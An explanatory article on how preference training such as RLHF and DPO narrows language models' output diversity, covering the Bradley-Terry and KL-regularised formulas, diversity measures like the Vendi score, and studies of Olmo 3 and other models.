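# Loss of output diversity after preference training and its effect on comparison-based feedback

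## What are preference training, comparison-based feedback and output diversity?

Preference training adjusts a language model towards answers that people, or other AI systems acting as judges, prefer. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and writes by drawing one token after another. Developers first train it to predict a large body of text, and then usually train it on example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Preference training comes after that. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method OpenAI credited when it announced ChatGPT.

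Preference training nearly always uses comparisons as its data. Someone reads two or more answers to the same prompt and marks the best one, without having to write a correct answer or score any of them. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, tried asking people for absolute scores and found that they struggled to give consistent ones. Comparisons were almost as useful as scores in tests on synthetic tasks. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online textbook on RLHF, that people and AI judges can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one.

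Output diversity is how much a model's answers differ from one another. It matters for comparison-based feedback because the answers a judge compares normally come from the model being trained, and if two answers are identical, the judge has no basis for preferring one.

### One prompt through a round of training

Suppose the prompt is "Should I tell my manager that I am looking for another job?" The model in training, called the policy in the literature, is a probability distribution over possible answers. Developers sample four answers, called candidates. Two advise waiting for a written offer, one advises telling the manager now in the hope of a raise, and one asks why the user wants to leave. A judge reads the candidates and picks the one that advises telling the manager now.

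Developers commonly use such choices to train the policy in one of two ways. In RLHF, they use many choices to fit a reward model, which is typically a language model with an extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single score. The policy then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on the pairs of answers. After either method, the policy responds to the same question with the advice to speak up more often and with the other answers less often. If the developers want more feedback, this changed policy supplies the next candidates.

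Developers usually repeat the cycle of collecting feedback and training on it. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes this as normal practice, and Lambert mentions 14 stages of data collection for Meta's Llama 2. Whether repetition helps seems to depend on the task. Ziegler and colleagues retrained their reward model 19 times on samples from the policy as it improved. For summaries of Reddit posts, people preferred the resulting model 71% of the time over one trained only with feedback on the original model's samples. The extra rounds made no real difference when the task was to continue a text in a given style.

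The judge only picks the better of the answers it is shown, so the winning answer may still be wrong. If the policy has stopped producing an answer, the judge never sees it, and the training data contains no judgment of it. Output diversity therefore affects feedback, because each round of training changes which answers the judge can compare in the next.

### The formulas

To learn scores from choices, developers need an assumption about how the two are related. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

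P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a 50% chance. A lead of one point gives 73%, two points 88%, three points 95%. Only the difference counts, so adding 100 to every score would change no prediction. Developers fit the reward model by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over all the pairs, which is the same as making the judges' actual choices as probable as possible. The loss is large when the model scored the rejected answer higher and close to zero when it already had the order right by a wide margin.

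The same idea extends to more than two candidates. Ziegler and colleagues showed people four answers at a time and modelled each answer's chance of winning as its e^r divided by the sum of e^r over all four. The labelers in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, ranked between four and nine answers per prompt. Nine ranked answers contain 36 pairs, but these pairs are far from independent evidence. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass.

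With a reward model in hand, the policy could simply chase the highest score. It would then drift into odd text that the reward model happens to overrate, so developers charge it for moving. They maximise

average reward − β · KL(policy ‖ reference model)

The reference model is a frozen earlier version of the policy, usually the one that came out of SFT. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which here is the average of log(π(y)/ref(y)) over the policy's own answers, where π(y) and ref(y) are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to answer y. If an answer is ten times as likely under the policy as under the reference model, the log ratio is about 2.3, so the penalty for that answer is 0.23 reward points when β is 0.1 and 2.3 when β is 1. A small β therefore lets the policy move far from the reference model.

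Preserving diversity was one of the early reasons for this penalty. Ziegler and colleagues wrote that it acts as an entropy bonus (a reward for spreading probability across more outputs) and also keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is reliable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) also wrote in *Direct Preference Optimization* that it preserves variety and prevents collapse onto single high-reward answers. Later sections cover how well it does this.

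DPO comes from the same objective. Rafailov and colleagues started from its known exact solution and turned it around, so that an answer's reward becomes β · log(π(y)/ref(y)) plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. Since Bradley-Terry only cares about differences, the shared term cancels. What remains is a loss with no reward model in it:

loss = −log σ( β · log(π(A)/ref(A)) − β · log(π(B)/ref(B)) )

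Here A is the preferred answer and B the rejected one. The policy's implied score for an answer measures how much more likely the policy makes that answer than the reference model does, and training pushes the implied score of A above that of B. Before training, the policy and reference are identical, so both scores are zero and the implied chance that A wins is 50%. If training doubles the probability of A and halves that of B, with β at 0.1, the implied chance rises only to about 53%. A low β therefore lets the probabilities shift a long way before the loss becomes small. The update also gives more weight to pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly.

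The original DPO method needs only one batch of preference pairs, which Rafailov and colleagues suggest sampling from the reference model. The trained policy then affects which responses are compared only if the developer collects new pairs from it.

### Comparisons in 2026

Training on comparisons is now one of several methods. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025, last revised November 2026) describes preference training alongside SFT and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks a maths answer or runs the code, so nobody has to compare responses. Developers combine these methods. The Chinese lab DeepSeek, for instance, finished training its R1 model with a stage that used both checkable problems and preference-based reward models.

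Human raters typically see two answers and mark a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Training then usually keeps only the winner and discards the strength of the preference. The work is expensive, and Lambert puts a smaller contract at around $500,000. He also reports a widespread view that the answers should come from the developer's own current family of models, because each model has its own tendencies and feedback on another model's answers transfers less well.

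Many teams avoid the expense of human comparisons by using an AI judge. They give a language model instructions, the user's question and both answers, and it returns A, B or a tie. Lambert says it is unknown how the leading developers now divide this work between people and AI. The amount of comparison data has grown. InstructGPT's reward model was trained on comparisons for 33,000 prompts, while Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, used about a million preference pairs.

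Comparison within larger groups has also become common. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm popular for reasoning tasks, samples several answers to one prompt, scores each one, and credits each answer with the difference between its score and the group's average. Each answer's credit therefore depends on the other answers the policy produced, even though no judge ranks them directly.

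Commercial services still document DPO, though OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning platform and has closed it to new users. OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization* guide describes training on a prompt, a preferred output and a non-preferred output, with β set by the user between 0 and 2. Together AI, which hosts and trains open models, recommends DPO for refining a model that already works. Thinking Machines' *DPO guide* gives the same loss as the original paper.

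### What "diversity" refers to

People use the word for several different properties, and a model can lose one while keeping another.

Token entropy, −Σ p log p over the possible next tokens, is zero if one token is certain and rises as the probability spreads out. A model can have high token entropy and still give the same advice every time, for example if the probability is split only between "wait" and "hold off". Lexical diversity is variety in the wording of whole answers, which researchers usually measure by counting distinct words or short word sequences. Semantic diversity is variety in what the answers mean. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) found models whose lexical diversity rose while their semantic diversity fell.

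Answers can also be diverse in values, meaning that they reflect the different positions people hold. Karouzos and colleagues separate this from statistical spread, because a model's answers can vary widely after it has dropped a whole viewpoint, or look nearly uniform while keeping the disagreements that matter. In the job example, ten answers could differ in timing and tone but all assume that the employee's own interest comes first.

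Output diversity can mean variation among repeated answers to the same prompt or variation between answers to different prompts. A model lacks diversity across prompts if it opens every reply with the same sympathetic sentence and closes with the same offer of further help. Comparison-based feedback depends most directly on variation within one prompt, because the judge sees only answers to the same prompt in each comparison.

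### Measuring it

To measure semantic diversity, researchers turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers produced by a separate model so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. The distance between them is one minus the cosine similarity, and the simplest diversity measure is the average distance over all pairs of answers.

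Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, borrowed a different idea from ecology, where a forest's diversity is the effective number of species in it. Arrange the similarities of n answers in an n-by-n table, divide every entry by n, and compute the table's eigenvalues λ, which here are non-negative and sum to one. The score is

Vendi = exp(−Σ λ log λ)

It is 1 if all the answers are identical and n if they are all unrelated.

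For the four answers about the job search, treat the two that advise waiting as identical and everything else as unrelated. The eigenvalues are then 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 0, the entropy is 1.04, and the score is e^1.04, or about 2.83. There are three distinct pieces of advice, but the result falls a little short of three because half of the answers give the same one. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) takes up this sensitivity to how common each item is and offers variants that give rare items more or less weight. Some other sets of four, worked out in the same way, show how the two measures behave:

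| Four candidates | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| All unrelated | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| Two identical, two others unrelated | 0.83 | 2.83 |
| Two identical pairs | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| Three identical, one unrelated | 0.50 | 1.75 |
| Four near-paraphrases (similarity 0.8 throughout) | 0.20 | 1.80 |
| All identical | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The near-paraphrases and the set with one dissenting answer have about the same Vendi score, although only the second set gives a judge a real choice. Average distance distinguishes the two, but it levels off as the number of kinds of answer grows. In a large sample split evenly among unrelated kinds of answer, it rises only from about 0.75 with four kinds to about 0.88 with eight, while the Vendi score doubles. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) groups the Vendi score with other measures that can be read as an effective number of distinct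 items, and this ease of interpretation is probably the Vendi score's main attraction.

Both measures depend on the quality of the embedding. "Tell her now" and "don't tell her yet" give opposite advice, but an embedding may well place them close together because they share a topic and most of their words. Karouzos and colleagues therefore added a classifier that checks whether one answer contradicts another. Even with it, they could not tell whether a model that gave contradictory answers was representing several points of view or was just incoherent.

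Sampling temperature, T, changes all of these numbers without any training. The model's raw token scores (logits) are divided by T before they become probabilities, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. If a model gives one token 90% and another 10%, the split becomes roughly 99 to 1 at T = 0.5 and 75 to 25 at T = 2. Near zero, the model always picks its top token. Raising the temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely whether or not they make sense, but it never changes which token ranks first. Any comparison of diversity between two models has to hold temperature fixed. For this reason, Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at 0.6, even though the base model's developers recommend 1.0.

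Less diversity is sometimes desirable. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half the population believes. A model should know about it but should not assert it in half of its answers. Similarly, if a model used to get a sum right nine times in sixteen and now gets it right every time, its answers are less diverse but its users are better off. Karouzos and colleagues separate such gains in correctness from genuine narrowing by measuring diversity over all the answers and over the correct ones alone. They count only the drop that persists among correct answers as genuine narrowing. This method needs an answer key, so it can't be used for questions that lack one, such as whether to tell your manager.

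## How much diversity do models lose, and at which stage of training?

Finished chat models usually give much more uniform answers than their base models, which have only been pretrained. Researchers measured every training stage of Olmo 3, an open model family, and found that it lost about two thirds of its semantic diversity, much of it during supervised fine-tuning, before preference training began. The size of the loss depends heavily on the task and the measure, and some measurements show no loss.

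### The early dispute over RLHF

The 2022 forum post *Mysteries of mode collapse* started much of the discussion. Its author, a researcher at the AI safety company Conjecture who writes as janus, compared OpenAI's text-davinci-002 with the older base model davinci. When asked "Are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 almost always replied that there is no one answer, often with a probability above 99% on each token. When asked for a random number between 0 and 100, it chose 97 most often, while davinci's answers were spread fairly evenly. Raising the temperature to 1.4 changed little, and at 1.9 the text became nonsense before the answers became usefully varied. When janus rewrote part of an answer and let text-davinci-002 continue, the model often returned to the same final sentence, word for word.

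The post's original title attributed the collapse to RLHF. janus then learned that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002 and added a correction. Another Conjecture post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, reported tests on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. That model no longer favored 97, and its collapse was weaker than that of text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had fine-tuned on highly rated samples. Across four prompts, no type of model consistently had the lowest entropy.

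These small tests measured the entropy of a single next token. One commenter objected that this measure can miss sameness across whole answers, such as every story ending in a wedding party. A 2024 workshop paper, *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, later found that SFT and reward-based training affect token-level diversity and whole-output diversity differently. The two sides of the forum dispute may therefore have been describing different kinds of diversity.

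In 2023, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues compared SFT and RLHF on two base models. They measured variety in wording, content and logic, among answers to the same prompt and across prompts. RLHF produced less varied summaries than SFT, although it performed better on inputs unlike the training data. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, however, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) note that the same experiments found no meaningful difference in diversity for instruction following.

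### Stage by stage in Olmo 3

The developers of Olmo 3 published its training data and a copy of the model from the end of each training stage, which let Karouzos and colleagues follow a full modern training process. They tested 13 checkpoints, all with about 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, drawing 16 answers to each prompt and using about 500 prompts for most tasks.

Apart from the base model, the checkpoints belong to three lines of training:

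- **Think** models write out their reasoning before they answer. Their SFT data consisted of about 2.3 million examples written by just two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO on about 200,000 pairs followed, and then reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.
- **Instruct** models answer directly. Their SFT started from the Think model that had already been through SFT, and added about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including several of OpenAI's GPT models. They then went through their own DPO stage and the same kind of reinforcement learning.
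- **RL-Zero** models skipped SFT and DPO. The developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, with different rewards for different versions.

The next table shows the change in semantic diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's level, averaged over the 15 tasks. Semantic diversity here is the average embedding distance between final answers, excluding any written reasoning.

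| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

DPO is the only preference training in the Think and Instruct lines, because their reinforcement learning used checkable rewards. It accounts for 4 points of the loss in one line and 23 in the other, much less than SFT does in either. A difference in sampling temperature cannot explain losses of this size, because lowering the base model's temperature from its recommended 1.0 to the study's 0.6 reduced its diversity by only 11%.

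The −38 for Instruct is a net figure. Its training started from a model that had 38% of the base diversity left, and SFT raised this to 62%. SFT thus lowered diversity in one case and raised it in another. Karouzos and colleagues think the data explains the difference, because two related teacher models write within a narrow range and a student trained on their answers copies that range. The evidence is only correlational, since the two datasets also differ in other ways. For example, the Instruct data contains no reasoning traces and includes examples of function calls.

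The effect of DPO seems to depend on how much diversity SFT has left. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, SFT removed only 8% of the base diversity in the Instruct line, and DPO then removed another 48%. On WildBench, a collection of requests from real users, SFT removed 61% and DPO just 2%. The small DPO loss in the Think line is therefore weak evidence that preference training is harmless. The experiment cannot show what DPO would do to a base model, because every model that went through both stages had SFT first. It also cannot show how RLHF with a reward model would have affected Olmo 3, because neither line used it.

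Reinforcement learning had mixed effects. It restored a little diversity in the Think line, but on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it reduced the Instruct line's diversity by 37% of the base level. RL-Zero kept nearly all of the base model's diversity, partly because most RL-Zero models changed little in other respects as well. They solved 50 to 61% of the GSM8K problems on the first attempt, against 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. One exception, a longer run with code rewards, raised first-attempt success on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from under 2% to 67%. The average distance between its answers still went up slightly, so large gains in accuracy can apparently come without a loss of overall spread.

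### Which tasks narrowed most

Averaged over all tasks, the Vendi score fell from about 3.4 in the base model to about 1.8 in the finished Think and Instruct models, out of a possible 16. The average hides large differences between tasks:

| Task | Base | Think after SFT | Instruct after SFT | Think, finished | Instruct, finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 2.1 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
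| Harder geometry (MATH-Geometry) | 2.4 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 3.8 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Contested topics (PRISM) | 4.6 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Real user requests (WildBench) | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| News summaries (XSum) | 5.2 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Short stories (WritingPrompts) | 6.9 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

The two columns for models after SFT matter most for feedback, because developers would normally draw the first candidates for comparison from such models. On PRISM, 16 answers from either line's SFT model amounted to at most two effective answers, so a judge would have had little choice between positions even before preference training.

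The Think model's outputs lost more diversity on easier mathematics than on harder mathematics. After SFT, it kept 36% of the base model's embedding distance on GSM8K, where 92% of its answers were right, and 54% on geometry, where about half were right. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that easy problems tend to have one dominant method, which the model learns to use every time.

Answers to questions about values and misconceptions also became much less diverse. The finished Think model had lost 78% of the base distance on PRISM and 79% on TruthfulQA, but it also lost 80% on XSum, an ordinary summarisation task. It kept about half of its diversity on WildBench, which the researchers group with PRISM as a test of plural values. On PRISM, SFT caused most of the loss in both lines, removing 75% of the base level for Think and 65% for Instruct.

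The narrower models were also better in most respects. An AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept nearly all of the base model's variety on stories, but the judge preferred its stories only about half the time, as one would expect if its writing had not improved.

Karouzos and colleagues tested whether switching off reasoning would reduce the sameness by making the Think models answer immediately. On most tasks the answers stayed as alike as before, and accuracy fell on hard problems. Summarisation was an exception, which the study's overall conclusion leaves out. On two of the three summarisation tasks, the average distance roughly doubled for the finished model, but quality fell steeply, so at least some of the extra variety was probably bad writing.

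### Fewer mistakes, or fewer good answers?

Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues found that the share of genuine narrowing varied widely between tasks:

| Task | Share of the loss that remained among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Instructions with checkable requirements (IFEval) | 83% |
| Three mathematics tasks | 57–64% |
| Short programming problems (MBPP) | 38% |
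| Programming problems (HumanEval) | under 10% |

On HumanEval, nearly all of the loss in diversity came from the disappearance of programs that didn't work. On IFEval, where a prompt might set a word limit or require a certain format, most of it came from answers that met the requirements becoming more alike.

The figures for code depend on how one compares programs. The table uses embeddings made for ordinary text, but the researchers also compared the structure of working programs directly, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). On MBPP, the average difference fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.59 in Think, a much clearer loss of diversity than the text embeddings show. On HumanEval, it fell only from 0.59 to 0.53.

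A large proportional loss of diversity can also be small in absolute terms. Among correct GSM8K answers, the base model's Vendi score was only 1.7, because there are few different ways to solve these problems, and the trained models scored about 1.3 to 1.6.

Even modest variety among correct answers can be useful, for example in voting, which here means sampling 16 answers and taking the most common one. On algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and the Think model without its reasoning both got about 49% right on a single attempt. The RL-Zero model had twice the diversity among its correct answers, and voting raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model. On TruthfulQA, voting made every model slightly worse because the most common answer was often the misconception.

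These figures cover only six tasks, which include neither PRISM nor the story prompts.

### Sameness in and between finished models

Olmo 3 is one family of fairly small models. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 70 models and reported 25 of them in detail. They drew 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests from real conversations, such as "Write a metaphor about time". In 79% of cases, a model's answers to one request had an average cosine similarity above 0.8. Fifty answers with a similarity of exactly 0.8 between every pair would have a Vendi score of about 3.5.

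Jiang and colleagues then tried min-p sampling, which discards tokens whose probability is too far below the top token's. This allows a higher temperature without as much nonsense. At a temperature of 2, the most extreme repetition became rarer, but 61% of answer pairs still had a similarity above 0.8.

Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. A plot of all the metaphors about time showed two main clusters, a large one around time as a river and a smaller one around time as a weaver. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models gave exactly the same motto for a self-help page.

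These figures measure how similar the answers are, not how much diversity training removed. Randomly paired answers from the whole collection had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues warn that this is only a guide to the scale. Answers to the same request should be more alike than answers to different ones. A survey of finished models also cannot show which stage of training caused any loss of diversity.

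*On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) also found narrow answers, but more difference between models. One set of prompts made requests such as a short story about a well-known chemist. In ten samples, current leading models used an average of 1.9 to 4 different valid names, depending on the model. Different models favoured different parts of the range of valid answers, so for prompts like this, candidates from several models would cover more of the range than candidates from one. Large parts of it appeared in no model's answers.

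The sameness extends to factual information. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), a study led from the University of Copenhagen, tested 27 models on 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop, using 200 wordings per topic based on real users' questions. The answers yielded around 70 million claims. Even the most diverse model, OpenAI's GPT-5, gave at least 18.7% less varied information than a Google search, according to the university's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026). The true gap is probably larger, because the researchers used the top 40 web pages for each topic and treated the result as a lower bound on the diversity of search.

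The Copenhagen team also aimed to measure change over time. GPT-5, one of the newer models, ranked highest, which is hard to reconcile with a steady decline in diversity from each generation to the next. But one model isn't enough to establish an upward trend, and a comparison with web search can't separate the effects of preference training from those of pretraining.

### Can a prompt bring the other answers back?

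A model that gives one view by default may still be able to give others when asked. If so, developers could prompt for the candidate responses that ordinary sampling leaves out. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether models keep this ability after training.

The researchers used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable actions that reflect opposite cultural values. The questions covered six pairs of values, such as individualism and collectivism. For each pair, the researchers trained two copies of a model, one towards each value. They applied SFT to versions of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4. They also applied DPO to GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF to Llama 3.1.

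All three methods moved the default answers towards the trained side. With SFT, after only a small part of the first pass through the data, the models chose that side on nearly all new questions. This happened even when the base model had leaned the other way, and it carried over to topics that were not in the training data.

Further training also weakened the models' ability to follow instructions. The researchers described one of the two values in the prompt and told the model to answer accordingly. They counted a question as a success only if the model could do this for both values. Success rates started high but fell as training went on, and they fell further with a weaker KL penalty. The decline came later in free-form answers, where some models could still argue for the opposing option after they had stopped picking it from a list.

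Refusals accounted for only a small share of the failures. In most cases, the model could no longer identify which of the two answers matched the value in the prompt. Training the model only to identify the matching answer restored much of the lost ability and left its default answers mostly unchanged, which suggests that the loss is partly reversible.

Dierking and colleagues deliberately made the training signal one-sided, and they do not present the experiment as describing commercial models. The results do show that SFT, DPO and RLHF can all produce the same kind of narrowing when the data favours one side, and that prompting for missing views may work less well the longer such training continues.

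### When the choice of measure changes the result

Most of the losses so far were measured with embedding distances. The contradiction classifier that Karouzos and colleagues added shows much smaller losses. A score of 1 is neutral, and higher scores mean that contradiction outweighs agreement. On TruthfulQA, the Think line lost 79% of its embedding distance, but its contradiction score barely changed, from 0.97 to 0.99. On PRISM, the score fell from 1.09 to 1.04 for Think and to 0.95 for Instruct. The classifier is weaker on long answers because it was built for single sentences. The researchers therefore paired the sentences of two answers by position, even if the answers made their points in a different order.

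A more serious objection is that embedding distance rewards nonsense. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, proposed counting only answers that meet a quality standard. In its simplest form, their measure is

effective semantic diversity = number of distinct valid answers / number of answers drawn

The test used 108 open-ended programming prompts, with 32 programs per prompt. A program was valid if it ran on every test input without errors and returned a result. Two programs counted as the same if they gave the same outputs on every input.

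Suppose a base model writes 32 programs, and the six that work all behave differently. Its score is 6/32, or 0.19. A preference-trained model also writes 32 programs, of which 28 work, but those 28 show only 12 different behaviours. Its score is 12/32, or 0.38. The second model is twice as diverse by this measure, although its working programs often repeat a behaviour and the base model's never do.

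The results followed this pattern, with preference-trained models showing lower embedding distance than SFT models but higher effective diversity. For code, the advantage in effective diversity was clear for models trained by reinforcement learning but not statistically significant for DPO. For short stories, which an AI judge rated for quality and similarity, both kinds of preference training produced higher effective diversity than SFT. When Shypula and colleagues looked only at working programs, the preference-trained models generally produced more duplicates.

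The preference-trained model is better for someone who wants several usable ideas, but a judge comparing two of its working answers is more likely to find them essentially the same.

Effective diversity still treats more variety as better. Skobelev and colleagues instead asked whether models vary as much as people do. They used the collision probability, which is the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match:

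C = Σ p²

where p is the probability of each possible answer. Dividing the model's C by the human C gives a ratio R. It is 1 if the model is as varied as people, above 1 if the model is too uniform, and below 1 if it is too varied. If people split evenly on a yes-or-no question, their C is 0.5. A model that says yes 95% of the time has a C of 0.905, so R is about 1.8. If instead 90% of people say yes and the model splits evenly, R is about 0.6.

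The researchers tested four small instruction-tuned models, two from Google's Gemma family and two from Qwen, on three large opinion surveys. Three of the models were too uniform, with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth was close to the human level. For code, the researchers measured structural similarity instead of exact matches, and found that both Gemma models were more uniform than human programmers while both Qwen models were more varied. Whether a finished model has too little diversity therefore depends on the model, the task and what it is compared with.

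Further SFT on human answers brought the models closer to the human level of diversity, whether they started above or below it. After roughly 3,000 survey examples, all four had median ratios within 10% of 1 on every survey. Smaller amounts of data could initially move a model further from the human level, and the model that had started closest to it temporarily became more than twice as uniform as people on one survey. Together with the recovery in Olmo 3's Instruct line, this is good evidence that SFT does not have to reduce a model's diversity if its examples are varied enough. However, a model can have a ratio of 1 and still prefer different answers from people. If 90% of people say yes and 90% of a model's answers are no, R is still 1.

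## Why does preference training narrow a model's outputs?

Preference training narrows a model's outputs partly because its objective turns small differences in reward into large differences in probability unless the KL penalty is strong. The data also contributes, because annotators tend to prefer text that sounds familiar and the example answers in SFT are often narrow before any comparison takes place. How much each cause contributes probably varies by model, and few experiments separate them.

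### The optimal policy

The usual objective, average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model, has an exact solution. For a single prompt, the policy π should maximise the average, over its own answers y, of

r(y) − β · log(π(y)/ref(y))

Taking −β outside and moving the reward inside the logarithm gives the same quantity in another form:

−β · log( π(y) / (ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β)) )

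The expression ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) is not yet a probability distribution, because it does not sum to one over all answers. Call its sum Z and divide by it:

π*(y) = ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective now equals β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). Z does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So the best policy is π*, which is the reference probability times e^(reward/β), rescaled to sum to one. DPO has the same optimum.

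Z cancels when one compares two answers, as GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out:

π*(A)/π*(B) = ref(A)/ref(B) × e^((r(A) − r(B))/β)

The optimal policy's preference for one answer over another grows exponentially with the reward gap divided by β, so a small β magnifies the gap. GX-Chen and colleagues give an example with β = 0.001, which they describe as common. If the reference model gives two answers the same probability and their rewards differ by 0.1, the optimal policy makes the higher-reward answer more than 10^43 times as likely as the other.

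### How a small majority becomes near-unanimity

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, applied this result to judges who disagree. Suppose the reference model gives 50% probability to each of two answers to the question about the job search, "wait for a written offer" and "tell your manager now". If 80% of judges prefer waiting, under the Bradley-Terry model this corresponds to a reward gap of log 4, or about 1.39 points. With β at 0.1, the optimal policy's odds in favour of waiting are e^((log 4)/0.1) = 4^10, or about a million to one. The policy therefore gives the advice that 20% of judges prefer only about once in a million answers.

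A 60/40 split produces odds of 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1, so the policy divides its answers roughly 98/2. In general, with a uniform reference model, the policy raises the judges' odds to the power 1/β. Slocum and colleagues put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1. The table shows how often the optimal policy gives answer A:

| Judges who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
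| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

These figures assume rewards on the Bradley-Terry scale. Only the reward gap divided by β matters, so the same β can have a strong effect in one system and a weak effect in another that scales its rewards differently.

The formula also applies to more than two answers if the judges' choices fit an extended Bradley-Terry model. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage and the other three options get 20%, 15% and 10%. With a uniform reference model and β = 0.1, the optimal policy would recommend the minimum wage about 99.996% of the time.

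*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls the near-disappearance of minority preferences "preference collapse". The paper notes that without a penalty, a 51/49 split is enough to make the policy give the majority's answer every time. This happens even if the reward model represents the judges perfectly, so collecting more comparisons or training a better reward model would not prevent it.

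Slocum and colleagues extend the point to wording, arguing that even if people barely care which of two synonyms a sentence contains, the optimal policy will use one of them nearly all the time. This claim is a little too strong. An exact tie in preference leaves the reference model's split unchanged, and at β = 0.1 a 55/45 preference becomes only an 88/12 split. At β = 0.01, though, even a 51/49 preference makes the policy use one synonym nearly all the time.

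Amplifying the majority can also be useful. Slocum and colleagues report that raters disagreed on 37% of the comparisons in their training data, and that much of this disagreement was probably random error. If one answer really is better and some raters misjudged it, a policy that strongly favors the majority's choice cancels their mistakes. But a 60/40 split has the same effect on training whether 40% of the raters were careless or 40% hold a different view.

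### When two answers are equally good

If two answers have the same reward, the exponential term is 1 and they keep the ratio they had in the reference model. Suppose the reference model solves a maths problem correctly by a common method 45% of the time and by a rare method 5% of the time, and gets it wrong the other 50%. Correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0. With β at 0.1, the optimal policy almost never answers wrongly, and it splits its correct answers 90/10 between the common method and the rare one.

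The rare method has doubled its share, from 5% to 10%, but the common one is still nine times as likely, and no value of β changes that split. GX-Chen and colleagues stress that lowering β does not help a rare answer that is only as good as the common one.

When all correct answers earn the same reward, the optimum of the training objective removes mistakes without making the correct answers less varied. Karouzos and colleagues did find narrowing among correct answers in Olmo 3, so it must have come from unequal rewards, the way training proceeds, or SFT. Unequal rewards are normal in preference training because a reward model rarely gives two different texts exactly the same score.

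A rare answer can overtake a common one if its reward is higher. The two become equally likely when the rare answer's lead in reward equals

β · log(ref(common)/ref(rare))

For a 90/10 split and β = 0.1, the rare answer needs a lead of 0.22 points to become as likely as the common one, which corresponds to about 55% of judges preferring it. If 60% prefer it, the policy gives it 86% of the time, and the formerly common answer becomes the rare one. At β = 1, the rare answer needs the support of 90% of judges to become equally likely, and with 60% support the policy gives it only 14% of the time. When the penalty is weak (low β), a slight majority of judges therefore determines almost all of the policy's output, while under a strong penalty the output depends mostly on the reference model's original probabilities. Xiao and colleagues regard this influence of the reference model as a bias in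 its own right.

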